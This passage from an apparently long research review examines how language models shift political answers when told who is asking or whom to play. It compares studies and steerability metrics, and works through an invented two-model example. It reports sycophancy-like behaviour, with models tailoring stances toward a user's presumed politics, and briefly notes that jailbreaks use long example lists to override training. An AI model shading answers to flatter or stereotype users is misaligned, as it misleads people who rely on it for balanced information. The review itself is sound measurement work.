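The effects of the two prompts differ by three points or more for the Left, the Greens and the CDU/CSU, which is more than the variation between repeated runs. Playing a CDU/CSU politician had a larger effect than answering one, but for the Left and the Greens, playing the politician had the smaller effect.

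Batzner and colleagues propose the term *persona-based steerability* for a model's tendency to shift towards the known positions of whichever persona the prompt mentions. They object to "sycophancy" because it implies flattery, and a benchmark can't measure a model's intent or how a user perceives the answer. This is partly a dispute about words, because if sycophancy only means that answers move towards what the user seems to believe, then the "I am" results are an example of it, whatever causes the shift.

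The more substantive claim is that models respond in much the same way to being told who is asking as to being told who they are. The German experiment supports this, but under unusual conditions. Few users are parliamentary party leaders, and a message that begins "I am Friedrich Merz", gives his year of birth and then asks for "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" looks a lot like the set-up for a role-play. The experiment also used models that are now old.

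Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked models to comment on short news items and described the user as a member of one of nine American political groups, such as "Committed Conservatives". In some versions the user also expressed an opinion, and in a further test with five models, the system prompt gave the model a political persona. The persona shifted the model's starting position, but it explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the user's description or opinion then moved the model. The effects of the persona and the user's description roughly added up, which suggests that they work at least partly separately. If models simply adopted the described user's identity, an explicit persona should have largely replaced the description's effect.

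The same study also casts doubt on the idea that models simply try to please. The description alone moved all 13 models towards the group's presumed politics, but the models that responded most to it tended to respond least to a stated opinion (a rank correlation of −0.76). When a "Committed Conservative" expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B moved almost seven points to the *right* on a 20-point scale. A model trying to please that user would presumably have followed the stated opinion rather than a stereotype of the group.

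These results call for some caution for two reasons. The AI judges that scored the answers agreed less when a description and an opinion appeared together, and the system prompt stated that the model was writing for a user "whose background is provided below", which may have encouraged it to tailor its answers. Still, together with the Heritage cue, the results make it likely that information about the asker has an effect of its own, as Törnberg and Schimmel maintain. It is much less clear whether that effect resembles flattery, and Batzner and colleagues have a point on that question.

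### 160 people's own ChatGPT accounts

In ordinary use, people rarely state their party before asking a question. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, tested how ChatGPT's answers are affected by what it has stored from earlier conversations. The researchers recruited 160 US users in five states with competitive Senate races in the four days before the November 2026 midterms. A browser extension sent political questions through each participant's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for.

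Participants told the researchers their politics, but the researchers didn't pass this on to ChatGPT. Each question was asked twice under each memory setting because ChatGPT's answers vary even when the setting stays the same. Two AI judges, which had no information about the setting, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). An answer with memory on and one with memory off differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers with memory off did. With memory on, answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's side.

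That is a very small shift. CITP equates 0.12 standard deviations with roughly 0.1 points on the judges' scale, so the shift towards the user's side was slightly less than 0.1 points, or between 1% and 2% of the scale. GPT-5 moved by almost 40% of the Political Compass scale under the conservative cue. The two scales measure different things, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about whom to vote for. The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone, so the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. They describe the results as preliminary.

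The shift may also have been larger than average for some people. A participant who had only asked ChatGPT about recipes gave it little to adapt to. If only a quarter of the accounts contained useful political information and the rest showed no shift, an average of 0.10 standard deviations would mean a shift of about 0.4 in that quarter.

### Why the effect was so much smaller

The most obvious difference is that ChatGPT had to infer the users' politics, though the effect isn't always small when a model has to do this. In *AI Pandering* (2026), AI-driven personas discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok without stating their ideology, and the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. Timoneda's scripted users gave their views on abortion but no party label. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all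 cases), GPT-5.5 averaged 6.8 when the user revealed nothing, 8.4 with strongly liberal users and 4.8 with strongly conservative ones.

In both of these studies, the user talked about the topic at length in the same conversation. The Princeton participants' questions revealed little, and their earlier chats may have had nothing to do with politics. How much information the model has about the user probably matters more than whether the user states a party.

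The form of answer a prompt asks for also affects what a model says. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises a TechCrunch report on a test by the research studio Convovo, which told models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races without hedging. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97% of its answers. In the Princeton audit, where ChatGPT was free to discuss both candidates, it almost never named anyone. When a model has to pick an option, any shift in its stance appears as a different choice, whereas an open answer can shift slightly by giving one argument more space.

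Descriptions of the user can still change open-ended answers a lot, shifting some models' commentaries by as much as nine points on Fu and colleagues' 20-point scale. But Fu and colleagues asked for an opinion, and Timoneda's users pressed twice for a direct answer. Many of the Princeton questions were requests for information, such as how tariffs had affected the country, and these probably leave less room for the user's politics to affect the answer.

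ChatGPT also differs from the models Törnberg and Schimmel tested, which they accessed through a developer interface with no system prompt. ChatGPT adds OpenAI's own instructions and tools for finding information. OpenAI similarly said that the Convovo test did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

The Princeton comparison may understate personalisation, because switching memory off doesn't make a user anonymous. CITP notes that models often still have access to the user's full name, approximate location and usage data. If ChatGPT adapts to those, it does so with memory on or off, so the comparison wouldn't detect it.

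None of these studies changes one factor at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributes. It would be useful to repeat the Princeton questions after adding a sentence about the user's party to ChatGPT's custom instructions, one of the two ways it retains users' opinions and preferences (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025). This would keep the product and the questions the same and change only how explicit the information is.

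### No prompt without an audience

A prompt that says nothing about the user doesn't make the asker neutral. Törnberg and Schimmel looked for a more neutral baseline by presenting the asker as an ordinary American answering a survey, a student doing civics homework, or a retiree who had received a survey in the post. On the 30 most partisan questions, the ordinary American moved the answers slightly away from the Democrats, by 0.035 on the distance scale. The retiree moved them by a similar 0.032, and the student made almost no difference. The conservative Republican moved them by 0.47.

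The labels "ordinary American" and "retiree" may sound mildly conservative, or the default prompt may suggest someone slightly to the left. The data fit either explanation, and there is no obvious way to decide which asker is neutral.

Most of the effect of having an ordinary American ask came from GPT-5. Its distance from Democratic respondents was 0.17 by default, 0.19 when a self-described progressive Democrat was asking, and 0.32 when an ordinary American was asking. So GPT-5 was about as close to Democrats by default as when a progressive was asking. With only 30 questions, some of this may be chance, but an average across six models can hide a sizeable response in one of them.

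A default stance is therefore always a default for some presumed audience. The models' answers did stay fairly close to those of Democrats for all three of these askers, so the left lean isn't limited to answers given to academics. But the default is a poor predictor of what a conservative user will read after mentioning their politics.

The presumed audience can also affect whether a model takes a position. When Timoneda's users revealed nothing about themselves, Claude Opus 4.8 always declined to take a position on abortion. It took one in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of its answers to everyone else. Someone who audited the model without giving it any information about the user would have concluded that it never takes a position on abortion.

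## How is steerability measured?

The experiments described so far measured steering in units that don't convert into one another, such as points on differently scaled tests or percentage agreement with a party. Researchers have proposed several more general metrics. Some measure how close a steered model comes to a target and others measure how far it has moved from its default, so the same model can score high on one kind and low on the other.

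### Closeness to a group of people

One of the earliest metrics comes from OpinionQA, the name that Santurkar and colleagues gave to their dataset of 1,498 Pew questions. They defined the *alignment* between two sets of answers as

alignment = average over questions of [1 − W / (N − 1)]

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the two answer distributions and N is the number of options. Identical distributions score 1, and distributions at opposite ends of the scale score 0. *Representativeness* is the alignment between a model's default answers and those of the US public or a group within it. Santurkar and colleagues computed it for nine models from OpenAI and a smaller developer, AI21 Labs. All 60 demographic groups in the data were closer to the overall public than any of the models was.

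To measure steerability, they tried to make each model answer like 22 of the groups, on 500 especially contentious questions. They told the model about the group in three ways. One prompt contained an earlier multiple-choice question with the group as its answer, another contained a short written biography, and the third told the model to pretend to be a member. For each question, they kept whichever prompt worked best:

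steerability towards a group = average over questions of the highest alignment with that group under any of the three prompts

Most models came somewhat closer to a group when steered towards it. But the gains were usually similar for every group, so the groups that a model had matched poorly by default were still matched less closely than others, and none of the gaps disappeared.

Even these modest gains may be slightly overstated. The steered score is based on three attempts at each question and the default score on one, so the steered score would probably be higher even if the prompts only changed answers at random.

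The formula doesn't include the model's default answers, so a high score may mean that the model was already close to the group before steering. It also penalises a model that moves too far. In an invented example, models A and B both give the left-coded answer 70% of the time by default. When told to answer as a conservative, A gives it 20% of the time and B gives it 60% of the time. If real conservatives give that answer 30% of the time, both models start at an alignment of 0.60, and steering raises A to 0.90 and B to 0.70. If real conservatives give it 55% of the time, both start at 0.85, and steering raises B to 0.95 but lowers A to 0.65. The ranking reverses even though the models behave the same way in both cases.

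A model can also score well by being indecisive. On a question with two options, a model that splits its answers evenly scores at least 0.5 with every group, while a model that always gives the same answer can score 0. This may partly explain why ada, an early OpenAI model without feedback training, had default scores of 0.79 to 0.82 with all five ideological groups, from very conservative to very liberal. The much more capable text-davinci-003 scored only 0.66 to 0.72.

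OpinionQA's remaining metric, *consistency*, applies only to the default stance. It is the share of topics on which the group a model matches best is also the group it matches best overall. The nine models scored between 0.39 and 0.62, and even the generally liberal ones were closer to conservatives on religion. The metric doesn't account for how small the gap between the best match and the next one is. Text-davinci-003's overall scores with liberals and very liberal people differed by only 0.01, so a tiny change could switch its best match.

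*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) applied the OpinionQA steering test to the reward models used in training. Most matched the target groups better without steering. *STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy instead of distance. It used 5,500 multiple-choice questions about the norms of contrasting Reddit communities, and counted how often a model picked the answer labelled as the community's own. The best models scored about 65%. Human experts scored only 81%, so the models' shortfall is better measured against that score (about 16 points) than against 100% (about 35 points).

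All of these scores treat questions one at a time. Suppose half of a group supports higher taxes, half supports gun control, and these are the same people. A model that answers each question at random would match the group perfectly on both but miss the correlation between them. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* tested for this with World Values Survey questions. A model fine-tuned on text from demographic groups came closer to people's answers on single questions than a model with persona prompts did. Neither model reproduced the correlations between questions well, and the fine-tuned model was worse at it.

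### Movement from the default

*Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) includes the model's default in its metric. The researchers used short first-person statements that express or reject one of 32 traits, such as agreeableness or political conservatism. They first asked the model whether it would say various statements. The *base profile* is roughly the share of answers that fit the trait. They then put other statements into the system prompt as "principles" to abide by, and asked again. The number of principles, k, is the *steering budget*.

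Their steerability index for movement towards a trait is

index = [W(default, top) − W(steered, top)] / W(bottom, top)

where "top" is the profile of a model whose every answer fits the trait and "bottom" is the opposite. A second index swaps top and bottom to measure movement away from the trait. Either index is negative if steering backfires.

The index's formula divides a model's movement by the full width of the scale, which is the same for every model. Miehling and colleagues nevertheless describe the index as measuring movement relative to the room a model has left, which they call its steering capacity. If a model's default is 70%, it is 0.30 from the top of the scale. If steering raises it to 90%, it is 0.10 from the top, so its index is (0.30 − 0.10) / 1 = 0.20, the difference between the two shares. Even if this model could be steered perfectly, it could score only about 0.30 upwards,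 compared with 0.70 downwards.

The main results table gives the average indices for personality traits with a single principle in the prompt (k = 1), which the paper calls one-shot steerability.

| Model | Towards the trait | Away from the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Granite 7B | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Granite 13B | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.10 | 0.35 |
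| Phi-3 Medium | 0.23 | 0.45 |

All six models seem easier to steer away from a trait than towards it. However, Llama 3 8B's default was already 0.978 on agreeableness and 0.955 on conscientiousness, so it had little room to move up.

The political results allow a rough correction for each model's starting point, because only two of the 32 traits, "politically liberal" and "politically conservative", are political by name. Llama 3 8B started at 0.990 on the liberal scale and 0.584 on the conservative one, so on average it could move up by 0.21 and down by 0.79. Its political indices were 0.17 up and 0.50 down, or about 80% and 64% of the available room. The same calculation gives 67% in both directions for Llama 3.1 8B, 22% up and 23% down for Granite 7B, and 31% up and 10% down for Granite 13B. The apparent asymmetry on political traits therefore seems to come mostly from where the models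 started. The two Granite models still moved much less than the Llama models, so the index does reflect real differences in steerability.

The index also doesn't show how probable each answer was. Miehling and colleagues compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and recorded only the more likely answer. A principle that lowers the probability of "yes" from 51% to 49% therefore changes the recorded answer, but one that lowers it from 95% to 55% does not.

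Plotting the index against k gives a *steerability curve*. More principles usually moved the models further, and the curves of the more advanced models rose higher and flattened sooner, perhaps because these models could infer the intended behaviour from one or two statements. The curve has reached *saturation* when stronger steering moves the model no further, or moves it less. Phi-3 Medium sometimes moved less as the list grew. Miehling and colleagues suggest that defences against jailbreaks may be responsible, since some jailbreaks use long lists of examples to override a model's training. A flat curve is ambiguous because a model at 98% may have stopped responding to added principles or may have little room left to move.

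Researchers can reduce a curve to a single number by taking its slope. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) does this for *activation steering*, which changes a model's internal activity directly instead of its prompt. The score is the slope of the best-fitting straight line relating the strength of the intervention to the model's average tendency to show the target behaviour. Showing the behaviour by default does not in itself raise a model's score. But if the true relationship levels off, the slope depends on which strengths the researchers tested.

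Miehling and colleagues also compared the index with free-text answers. Llama 3 8B's default had scored as almost completely agreeable in the forced yes/no format. But when asked in free text "Do you often start arguments with people?", the model by default declined to describe itself, saying it was an AI assistant without personal opinions. With one callous principle in the prompt, it answered, "Yeah! I love to stir the pot".

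### Ranges, distances and pass marks

Some metrics leave out the default or the direction of movement. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate government actions that restrict rights, from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse). One system prompt cast the model as a staunch defender of individual rights, and another as a staunch defender of government authority. Their steerability score is the highest average rating minus the lowest, in practice the difference between the two personas' averages. For the invented models, the equivalent is 70 percentage points for A (from 20% to 90%) and 15 for B (from 60% to 75%). These ranges would be the same if the default were 65% instead of 70%, so they don't show which way a model moves more easily.

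Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (*Greener Than Humans?*, 2026) used questions from a German environmental survey to place models on two scales from 0 to 10, one for emotional concern and one for beliefs about the environment. They measured the straight-line distance between a model's default position and its position in a professional role, such as chief financial officer. On average, Grok 4.1 moved 2.03 points and GPT-5.2 moved 1.28. The distance doesn't reflect direction, so a model that became greener as a financial officer would get the same score as one that became less green by the same amount. The researchers also measured how closely the models matched the views of five real groups of Germans when the user claimed to belong to one of them. Grok was the most accurate of three models, but missed by an average of 1.95 points.

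A stricter approach is to set a pass mark. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) gave models everyday dilemmas with two possible actions, one for each side of a cultural value such as individualism versus collectivism. They told the model to follow one side's principle, and separately the other's. A question counts as steerable only if the requested action is more likely both times, averaged over both orders of the options. Model A would pass this test, but Model B would fail despite its ten-point shift, because it still prefers the left-coded answer when told to answer as a conservative.

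Dierking and colleagues also tried to find out why steering fails. They asked the model which of the two actions matched the principle, without asking it to follow the principle. A failure counts as "can't" if the model doesn't know which action matches, and as "won't" if it knows but chooses the other one. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side of a value, which made the models progressively harder to steer towards the other side. Most of the failures were "can't" failures. Some partly trained versions could still argue for the opposing side in their own words after they had stopped choosing its option, so a multiple-choice test may show a loss of steerability earlier than free text does.

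### Matching a persona in free text

Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, measured steerability using free text. They gave seven models personas that each combined a demographic group with an opinion, such as a political liberal who supports a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants, and asked for statements this person would agree with. GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the persona's opinion or the opposite one.

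steerability = statements that support the persona's opinion / all statements

GPT-4's judgements agreed closely with those of human raters on a sample of 1,200 statements (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81).

Some personas were *incongruous*, meaning that they paired a group with an opinion its members are less likely than others to hold, such as a liberal who wants higher military spending. Among Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative, 44.5% hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side. The models scored 9.7 percentage points lower on incongruous personas than on congruous ones. The gap was largest in politics, where they scored 75.9% on incongruous personas and 92.5% on congruous ones. GPT-3.5 scored 100% on congruous political personas but 83.5% on incongruous ones, although the opinion was explicit in the prompt. When the models failed, they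 often wrote what a typical member of the group would think.

A model can score high on steerability even if its statements lack variety. GPT-3.5 was the most steerable of the seven models, but its statements were also the most alike, with less than half the semantic diversity of those from Llama 2 70B. Fifty versions of the same conservative sentence would score 100%, but they would be a poor simulation of 50 different conservatives.

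The score doesn't subtract the default either. Model B gives the left-coded answer 75% of the time when told to answer as a progressive, only 5 percentage points more often than without the instruction. Liu and colleagues did measure the models' default answers to the corresponding survey questions, and found that they barely predicted steerability. Models were easier to steer towards the side they had favoured in the survey only 51.5% of the time, and the default explained about 2% of the variation in steerability. This may be partly because picking an option in a survey and writing a statement for someone else are different skills.

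### Side effects

An instruction can also change aspects of a model's output that it wasn't meant to change. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) studied this in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* by asking models to rewrite texts. They used fixed formulas to measure each text's reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, and scaled each measure from 0 to 1, so every text is a point in a four-dimensional space. A request such as "make this much harder to read" defines a target point, and the *steering error* is the distance between the rewritten text and the target.

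They then split the error into two parts:

miscalibration = error along the requested direction / distance requested

orthogonality = movement at right angles to the requested direction / distance actually moved

Suppose a text starts at 0.3 on both reading difficulty and formality, and the user wants difficulty raised to 0.7 with no change in formality. The model returns a text at 0.6 on both. The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.32. Miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, because the increase in difficulty was a quarter smaller than requested. Orthogonality is 0.3 / 0.42 ≈ 0.71, because the model raised formality as much as difficulty. A metric based only on reading difficulty would record the mild undershoot but not the unrequested rise in formality.

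In the main test, each of 2,048 requests asked for changes to three of the four attributes. Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing attribute levels at random. Its median orthogonality was 0.718, or about 46 degrees away from the requested direction. In the Llama family, larger models were much better calibrated but had only slightly smaller side effects. More detailed prompts didn't eliminate the side effects.

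Chang and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B had a median error of 0.404 when the request changed difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when it changed them in opposite directions. Texts that are hard to read are usually formal, and the model seems to treat the two as linked. Models also had trouble with combinations that are unusual among people, such as the incongruous personas in Liu and colleagues' study and the authoritarian-left persona, which Gemma and Qwen models followed on economics but only half followed on social questions.

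A model can avoid all side effects, and so score low on orthogonality, by ignoring the request and copying the original text. Llama 3.1 8B did this in 13% of its responses to a simpler version of the test. When Chang and colleagues trained this model only to minimise side effects, the side effects nearly disappeared, but its miscalibration rose by about half.

Researchers could apply the method to political stances by treating each topic as a dimension. An instruction to take a conservative position on taxes should change the model's answers on taxes but not on abortion. If researchers average a questionnaire's scores over topics, they can't distinguish this change from a general shift to the right.

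### Log-odds

Percentages are awkward for comparing shifts that start from different probabilities. A rise from 50% to 60% and a rise from 89% to 99% are both ten points, but the second cuts other answers from 11 in 100 to 1 in 100. *Log-odds* reflect this difference. They are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability of an answer. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and the scale has no upper or lower limit. The rise from 50% to 60% is a shift of 0.41 in log-odds, while the rise from 89% to 99% is a shift of 2.50.

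There is some evidence that this is a natural scale for steering. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a prompt as evidence about which persona the model should adopt. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds, and taking logarithms turns this into addition:

log-odds after the prompt = default log-odds + weight of the evidence in the prompt

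If evidence adds to a model's log-odds, the same evidence has a large effect on a probability near 50% and a small one near 0% or 100%. Bigelow and colleagues gave small models up to 128 examples of answers from personas such as a narcissist, and combined this with activation steering. A formula that added the two effects in log-odds made predictions that had a correlation of 0.98 with the models' probabilities on data it had not been fitted to. Because they used lists of examples, this doesn't establish that a single instruction such as "answer as a conservative" adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the model's default.

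Models A and B both have a default of 70%, which is log-odds of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. The conservative instruction moves A to 20%, or ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, a shift of 2.23 towards the conservative answer. It moves B to 60%, or 0.41, a shift of 0.44. The progressive instruction moves A to 90%, or 2.20, a shift of 1.35 towards the progressive answer. It moves B to 75%, or 1.10, a shift of 0.25.

In percentage points, A moves 2.5 times as far towards the conservative answer as towards the progressive one (50 against 20). In log-odds the ratio is about 1.7, so the lack of room above 70% accounts for some of the asymmetry, but A still moves more easily towards the conservative answer. As a share of the available room, however, the two movements are almost equal, at 71% and 67%. Log-odds have the better theoretical justification, but a modest asymmetry that disappears on another reasonable scale is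 not a firm finding.

Recent work uses log-odds to compare different kinds of steering. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found that putting a text in the system prompt typically shifted a model's log-odds about 11 times as much as activation steering based on the same text and applied at the standard strength.

Log-odds are hard to estimate when a probability is close to 0% or 100%. If a model never gives the left-coded answer in 100 samples, its true probability could be 1% or 0.01%, and the log-odds would be −4.6 or −9.2. Researchers should also compute the shift for each question before averaging. Two questions at 99% and 41% average 70%, which has log-odds of 0.85, but the mean of their log-odds is 2.12. Log-odds require two categories, so abstentions and neutral answers need a separate count. Even with 100 answers per prompt,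 the 95% interval for B's shift of 0.44 runs from about −0.14 to 1.03, which includes zero.

### The two invented models on each metric

The table applies the metrics to models A and B, treating each answer as one response to the persona. A cell is blank where the metric needs information that the example doesn't contain. OpinionQA's steerability score needs the answers of real conservatives or progressives, its consistency score needs several topics, and Chang and colleagues' measures need a target and at least one other dimension.

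| Metric | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Steerability, Santurkar and colleagues | | |
| Consistency, Santurkar and colleagues | | |
| Index towards the conservative answer, Miehling and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Index towards the progressive answer, Miehling and colleagues | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Range between personas, Samway and colleagues | 70 points | 15 points |
| Steerable in both directions, Dierking and colleagues | yes | no |
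| Answers matching the conservative persona, Liu and colleagues | 80% | 40% |
| Answers matching the progressive persona, Liu and colleagues | 90% | 75% |
| Miscalibration and orthogonality, Chang and colleagues | | |
| Log-odds shift towards the conservative answer | 2.23 | 0.44 |
| Log-odds shift towards the progressive answer | 1.35 | 0.25 |

A is more steerable in every filled row, but the size of the difference varies between rows. Under the progressive instruction, B's share of matching answers is five-sixths of A's, while B's log-odds shift is less than a fifth of A's. The share of matching answers mostly reflects the default the two models have in common.

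## How far do current models move when told to take a side?

A paragraph of instructions can move commercial models about halfway across a political scale, at least on a questionnaire. In May 2026, Bućan and colleagues at the University of Zagreb gave seven commercial models a political test with and without a persona in the system prompt. One of the test's scales rates views on government from 0 (full authority) to 100 (full liberty). A hardline authoritarian persona moved the models' average score from about 56 to about 6, and all seven ended on the authoritarian side.

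Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the same questionnaire to 26 models without personas, and they scored from 45 to 72 on this scale. So the persona moved the average model almost twice as far as the 27-point gap between the lowest and highest scores in this larger group.

### Seven models and twelve personas

Bućan and colleagues gave the 8values quiz to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V3.1, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview. Newer models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, have come out since. 8values is an online quiz with 70 statements and five possible answers to each, including "neutral". It gives scores from 0 to 100 on four scales: economy, diplomacy, government and society.

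The twelve personas covered four directions (economic left, economic right, libertarian and authoritarian) at three strengths. The moderate personas used hedged language, while the most extreme were uncompromising. The revolutionary leftist, for example, regarded all wealth as structural theft. Each model answered 70 questions ten times under each of 13 conditions (the twelve personas and the default), for a total of 63,700 answers across all models.

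A long system prompt might change a model's answers through its length alone. To check this, the researchers wrote a 228-word persona with no political content, "The Reflective Inquirer", and gave it to DeepSeek. It moved the model by 3.9 points, compared with an average of 37.8 for the four most extreme political personas. They tested only one of the seven models this way, but the difference is so large that length is unlikely to explain much of the movement in the others. Kunkel and colleagues included the neutral role of a "helpful assistant" in their environmental study for a similar purpose. A more serious limitation of the audit is that each persona had only one version, so we can't tell from it how much paraphrasing a persona would change the result.

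### The dispersion score

To compare models, Bućan and colleagues placed each one on a plane with the economic and society scales as its axes, and computed

dispersion = average over the 12 personas of the distance between the model's steered position and its default position

Suppose a persona moves a model from 70 to 40 on the economic scale and from 65 to 25 on the society scale. The distance is √(30² + 40²) = 50 points. Dispersion is the average of twelve such distances, so it combines mild and extreme personas and doesn't record direction. For instance, it doesn't show that the models moved further right than left, though that difference partly reflects where they started.

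Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 had the highest dispersion, both at 33.3. GPT-5 scored 31.4, Claude 29.2, Grok 28.8, Gemini 26.5 and DeepSeek 24.0. The 95% intervals of neighbouring models overlap substantially, so the researchers don't treat this as a strict ranking. Instead, they put the first three models in an upper group and the other four in a lower one, and report a p-value of 0.029 for the difference. They acknowledge that they chose the groups after seeing the scores. This test always gives 1/35, or 0.029, when it compares the top three of any seven different scores with the bottom four, so the p-value is not evidence that the groups differ.

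The models may still differ in how steerable they are, even though their intervals overlap. The researchers computed the intervals by resampling the twelve personas, and they are probably wide because an extreme persona moves any model much further than a moderate one. Since every model got the same personas, comparing the models persona by persona would be a more sensitive test. The models' ranking was also somewhat consistent across the four scales. Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 moved furthest on all four, and DeepSeek was always in the bottom two. Gemini was less consistent, moving an average of 22.1 points on the economic scale but only 12.3 on the society scale.

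### Saturation and neutral answers

Under the economic-left personas, stronger language didn't always move a model further. Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok ended up closer to their defaults with the revolutionary leftist persona than with the medium-strength one. On the economic scale alone, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 did too, bringing the total to five of the seven models. Those two kept moving away from their defaults on the society scale, so their total distance still grew.

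Bućan and colleagues see this as evidence against the idea that the models merely give whatever answers the prompt seems to call for, because such a model should move further as the persona becomes more extreme. They suggest that safety training might hold models back from extreme positions, but accept that their data can't establish this. There are also simpler explanations. With the revolutionary persona, the models were on average within eight points of the left end of the economic scale, so they had little room to go further. A model playing a revolutionary convincingly might also reject some moderate reforms that a social democrat would support, which would make its score less left-wing on a questionnaire that includes such reforms.

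The researchers ruled out one explanation, that the models were hedging. By default, 38% of all answers were neutral, but under the revolutionary leftist persona only 2% were. The default rate ranged from 6% for Gemini to 82% for Qwen3.6. Qwen3.6's high dispersion therefore combines moves from neutral to one side with moves from one side to the other. A model that mostly answers "neutral" starts near the centre of every scale, so its default position is weak evidence of which way it would lean if it had to choose.

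### The same questions move in every model

Bućan and colleagues also calculated how far each model moved on each of the 70 questions and compared these patterns between every pair of models. Under the extreme personas, the average rank correlation was 0.66 for the libertarian direction, 0.73 for the economic left, 0.79 for the authoritarian direction and 0.81 for the economic right. Under the moderate personas, it was only 0.34 to 0.46. With the hardline authoritarian persona, all seven models moved in the same direction on about three-quarters of the questions.

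The high correlations between models could come from similar defaults and ordinary instruction-following. If two models agree with a statement by default and a persona clearly requires disagreement, both will shift by a similar amount, even if they have nothing else in common. The researchers do not infer a shared internal mechanism. In practice, switching to another company's model would probably do little to change which answers an extreme persona affects.

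### Asking for an unusual combination

In two smaller experiments, Bućan and colleagues used personas that specify a position on two scales at once, such as left-wing economics with authoritarian government. They ran each persona five times per model and measured what share of the plane formed by the two scales lay between the model's four steered positions. On the economic and government scales, the share was 31–39% for Qwen3.6, Grok, GPT-5 and Kimi K2, but only 13–15% for Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini.

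Every model except Grok came closer to the familiar combinations, left-libertarian and right-authoritarian, than to left-authoritarian and right-libertarian. Grok followed the pattern too when the experiment paired economics with society instead of government. The personas also affected a scale they didn't cover. The authoritarian-right persona included nothing about tradition or progress, but it moved all seven models to the traditional side of the society scale. These results fit the side effects in Chang and colleagues' rewriting test and the half-followed authoritarian-left persona in *Navigating the digital spectrum*.

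The questionnaire may be partly responsible, because a single 8values statement can count towards several scales, which makes some combinations hard for anyone to reach. But that can't explain why three models covered so much less of the plane than the other four. Those three must have moved a long way towards authority when the persona was simply authoritarian, because otherwise the average across all seven models could hardly have fallen to 6. A model can therefore seem very easy to steer with a simple persona but fairly hard to steer with a more complicated one.

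### Which matters more, the model or the prompt?

Researchers often calculate how much of the variation in scores each factor accounts for in experiments like these. Bućan and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation on the economic scale and 93% on the society scale to the persona, and 2.5% and 0.7% to the choice of model. Sakhawat and colleagues attribute 90% to 98% of the variation to the model, depending on the scale, and less than 2% to the prompt.

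These results don't conflict, because the two studies varied different parts of the prompt. Bućan and colleagues changed the persona and kept the wording fixed. Sakhawat and colleagues used no personas and changed only the phrase that introduced each statement, which is a narrow test of wording. They tried ten phrases from Röttger and colleagues' study on seven models: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, Mistral Large, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick.

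The share of variation attributed to a factor depends on how widely each factor varies in the experiment. Twelve personas that span the political spectrum will produce a lot of variation, as Bućan and colleagues acknowledge, and ten near-synonyms will produce very little. One of the seven models in the wording test landed in the libertarian-right quadrant of the Political Compass, far from the usual position, and an outlier like that increases the models' share. If Sakhawat and colleagues had added the twelve personas to their experiment, the models' share would have fallen sharply, even though none of the models had changed.

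Bućan and colleagues argue that their low figure for the model is informative because a model that resisted steering would have raised it, but this is doubtful. The invented models A and B from earlier both give 70% left-coded answers by default. A moves to 20% with a conservative persona and 90% with a progressive one, while B moves only to 60% and 75%. Across these six numbers, the persona accounts for about two-thirds of the variation and the model for less than 4%, even though B is much harder to steer than A. The remaining 29% is the *interaction*, which arises because the two models respond differently to the same persona.

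In the Zagreb data, the interaction between model and condition, which reflects differences in steerability, was 8.4% on the economic scale and 5.1% on the society scale. These figures are several times the model's own share, which was 2.5% and 0.7%. Those lower figures mean only that the models' scores, averaged over all the conditions, were close together.

The same caution applies to the finding that wording hardly matters. The share attributed to wording includes only shifts shared by all the models. If a phrase moves one model left and another right, the effect falls into the unexplained remainder, which was between 1.5% and 8% in the wording test. That remainder is still small, so these models seem steadier than GPT-3.5, which moved about three points under the same phrases. But a small share of a wide spread can still be a noticeable shift for one model.

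### System prompts that did little

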